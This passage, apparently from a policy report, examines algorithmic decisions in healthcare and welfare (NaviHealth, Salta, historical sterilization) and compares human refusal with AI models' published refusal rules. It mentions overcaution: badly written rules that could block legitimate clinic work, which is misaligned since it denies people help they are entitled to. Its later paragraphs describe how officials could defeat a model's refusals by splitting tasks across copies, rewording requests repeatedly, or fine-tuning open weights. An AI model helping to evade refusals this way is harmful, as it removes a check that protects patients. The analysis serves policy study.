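Mökander and Schroeder hope that AI could make elections more useful. They argue that officials who want a machine to optimize a policy, such as a tax system designed to reduce inequality, must first write down its exact goal, which the public can then debate. Van Wagenen's vague phrase "socially unfit" would have been harder to defend if he had needed to specify a number for each deaf printer. But people can debate a goal only if they know about it. NaviHealth had written down a precise target of 1%, and the public learned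 of it from leaked documents.

Within days of the governor's interview, journalists in Argentina published what Salta's ministry had collected, and feminist groups wrote an open letter against the system. The country was debating abortion that week, so the project got far more attention than a database normally would, but the ministry still did not give the critics the evidence they had asked for. In the United States, a Senate subcommittee heard Gloria Bent testify about her husband's care, and the inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators find out why the insurers' first decisions were so often wrong. The administrators did not say whether they agreed.

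### Staff who can say no

Many German doctors in private practice did not report their patients for sterilization. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to preserve this kind of independence. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and "remain aware" of automation bias. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

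Human reviewers catch some errors, but far from all. In the CORA experiment, the dermatology doctors' own judgement protected them from only about a third of the system's mistakes, even though they had time to think and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

NaviHealth formally had human oversight, because a physician made the final decision in every case. In 2021, case managers complained that one physician kept overruling them, including on patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Staff members' jobs also depended on agreeing with the algorithm, so training them about automation bias would have done little good. An oversight rule should therefore also forbid employers to punish staff for disagreeing.

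The political theorists Sparks and Jayaram, whom Mökander and Schroeder cite, make a respectable argument for giving clerks and officials less discretion. They argue that automation can make people more equal, because nobody then depends on an official's goodwill. German patients did depend on it, since a family doctor might keep quiet where an asylum director would not. A machine would treat all patients alike, which is good if its rule is fair, but an unfair rule would then also apply to those whom a kind or lazy doctor would have spared.

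Suppose a programme needs ten people to cooperate and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. One refusal rarely stops a programme, since managers can find a replacement, but it causes delay, and the person who refused may tell outsiders. NaviHealth's case managers lost most of their arguments inside the company, yet the public knows about the 1% target largely because former employees and others gave reporters information. If software had assembled the files and issued the denials by itself, there might have been nobody to tell reporters.

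### A model that says no

A language model can refuse a request, which the software in Salta could not. Developers now publish rules about when their models should refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

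OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to facilitate crimes against humanity, genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a small set of hard rules like these cannot be overridden, while users and developers can change many defaults. The hard rules are constraints in this report's sense. They do not rule out all work for governments, since OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships support uses that "strengthen public health".

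Both sets of rules would probably stop a model from planning something like the T4 killings. Virginia's programme is a harder case because it had a statute, hearings, appeals and the Supreme Court's approval, so a model looking for "illegitimate" power might have found none. International law now treats enforced sterilization as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. That would help a model recognize a large campaign, but it might not help when a county hospital asks for a letter persuading one patient to sign a consent form. A request to estimate how many days an 85-year-old will need in a nursing home is also ordinary, regardless of how the insurer uses the estimate.

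Dividing the work among copies of a model would make refusal less likely, as dividing it did for the consultants who marked forms in Berlin and never met a patient. An official could ask one copy to clean a list of names, another to rank them by risk and a third to schedule appointments. Each request would look harmless on its own. A human clerk might hear from a colleague what the list was for, but separate copies of a model have no such informal contact.

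A model's refusal is a weaker check when an official can ask again. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the official words it in ten different ways, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. At a refusal rate of 99%, it is about 10%. The official could also switch to a model with downloadable weights and train it to stop refusing, or use a conventional statistical program, which can't refuse.

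A model's refusals have some advantages over a person's. The model has no salary to lose, and its developer can give every copy the same rule at once, so a patient's protection would not depend on which office handled her file. But the developer can withdraw the rule just as quickly, and a badly written rule could leave thousands of clinics unable to get the model's help with legitimate work, such as explaining voluntary sterilization to a woman who wants it. Outside assessors could test for both failures by giving a model the same sterilization request with and without the patient's consent and publishing how often it helps in each case.
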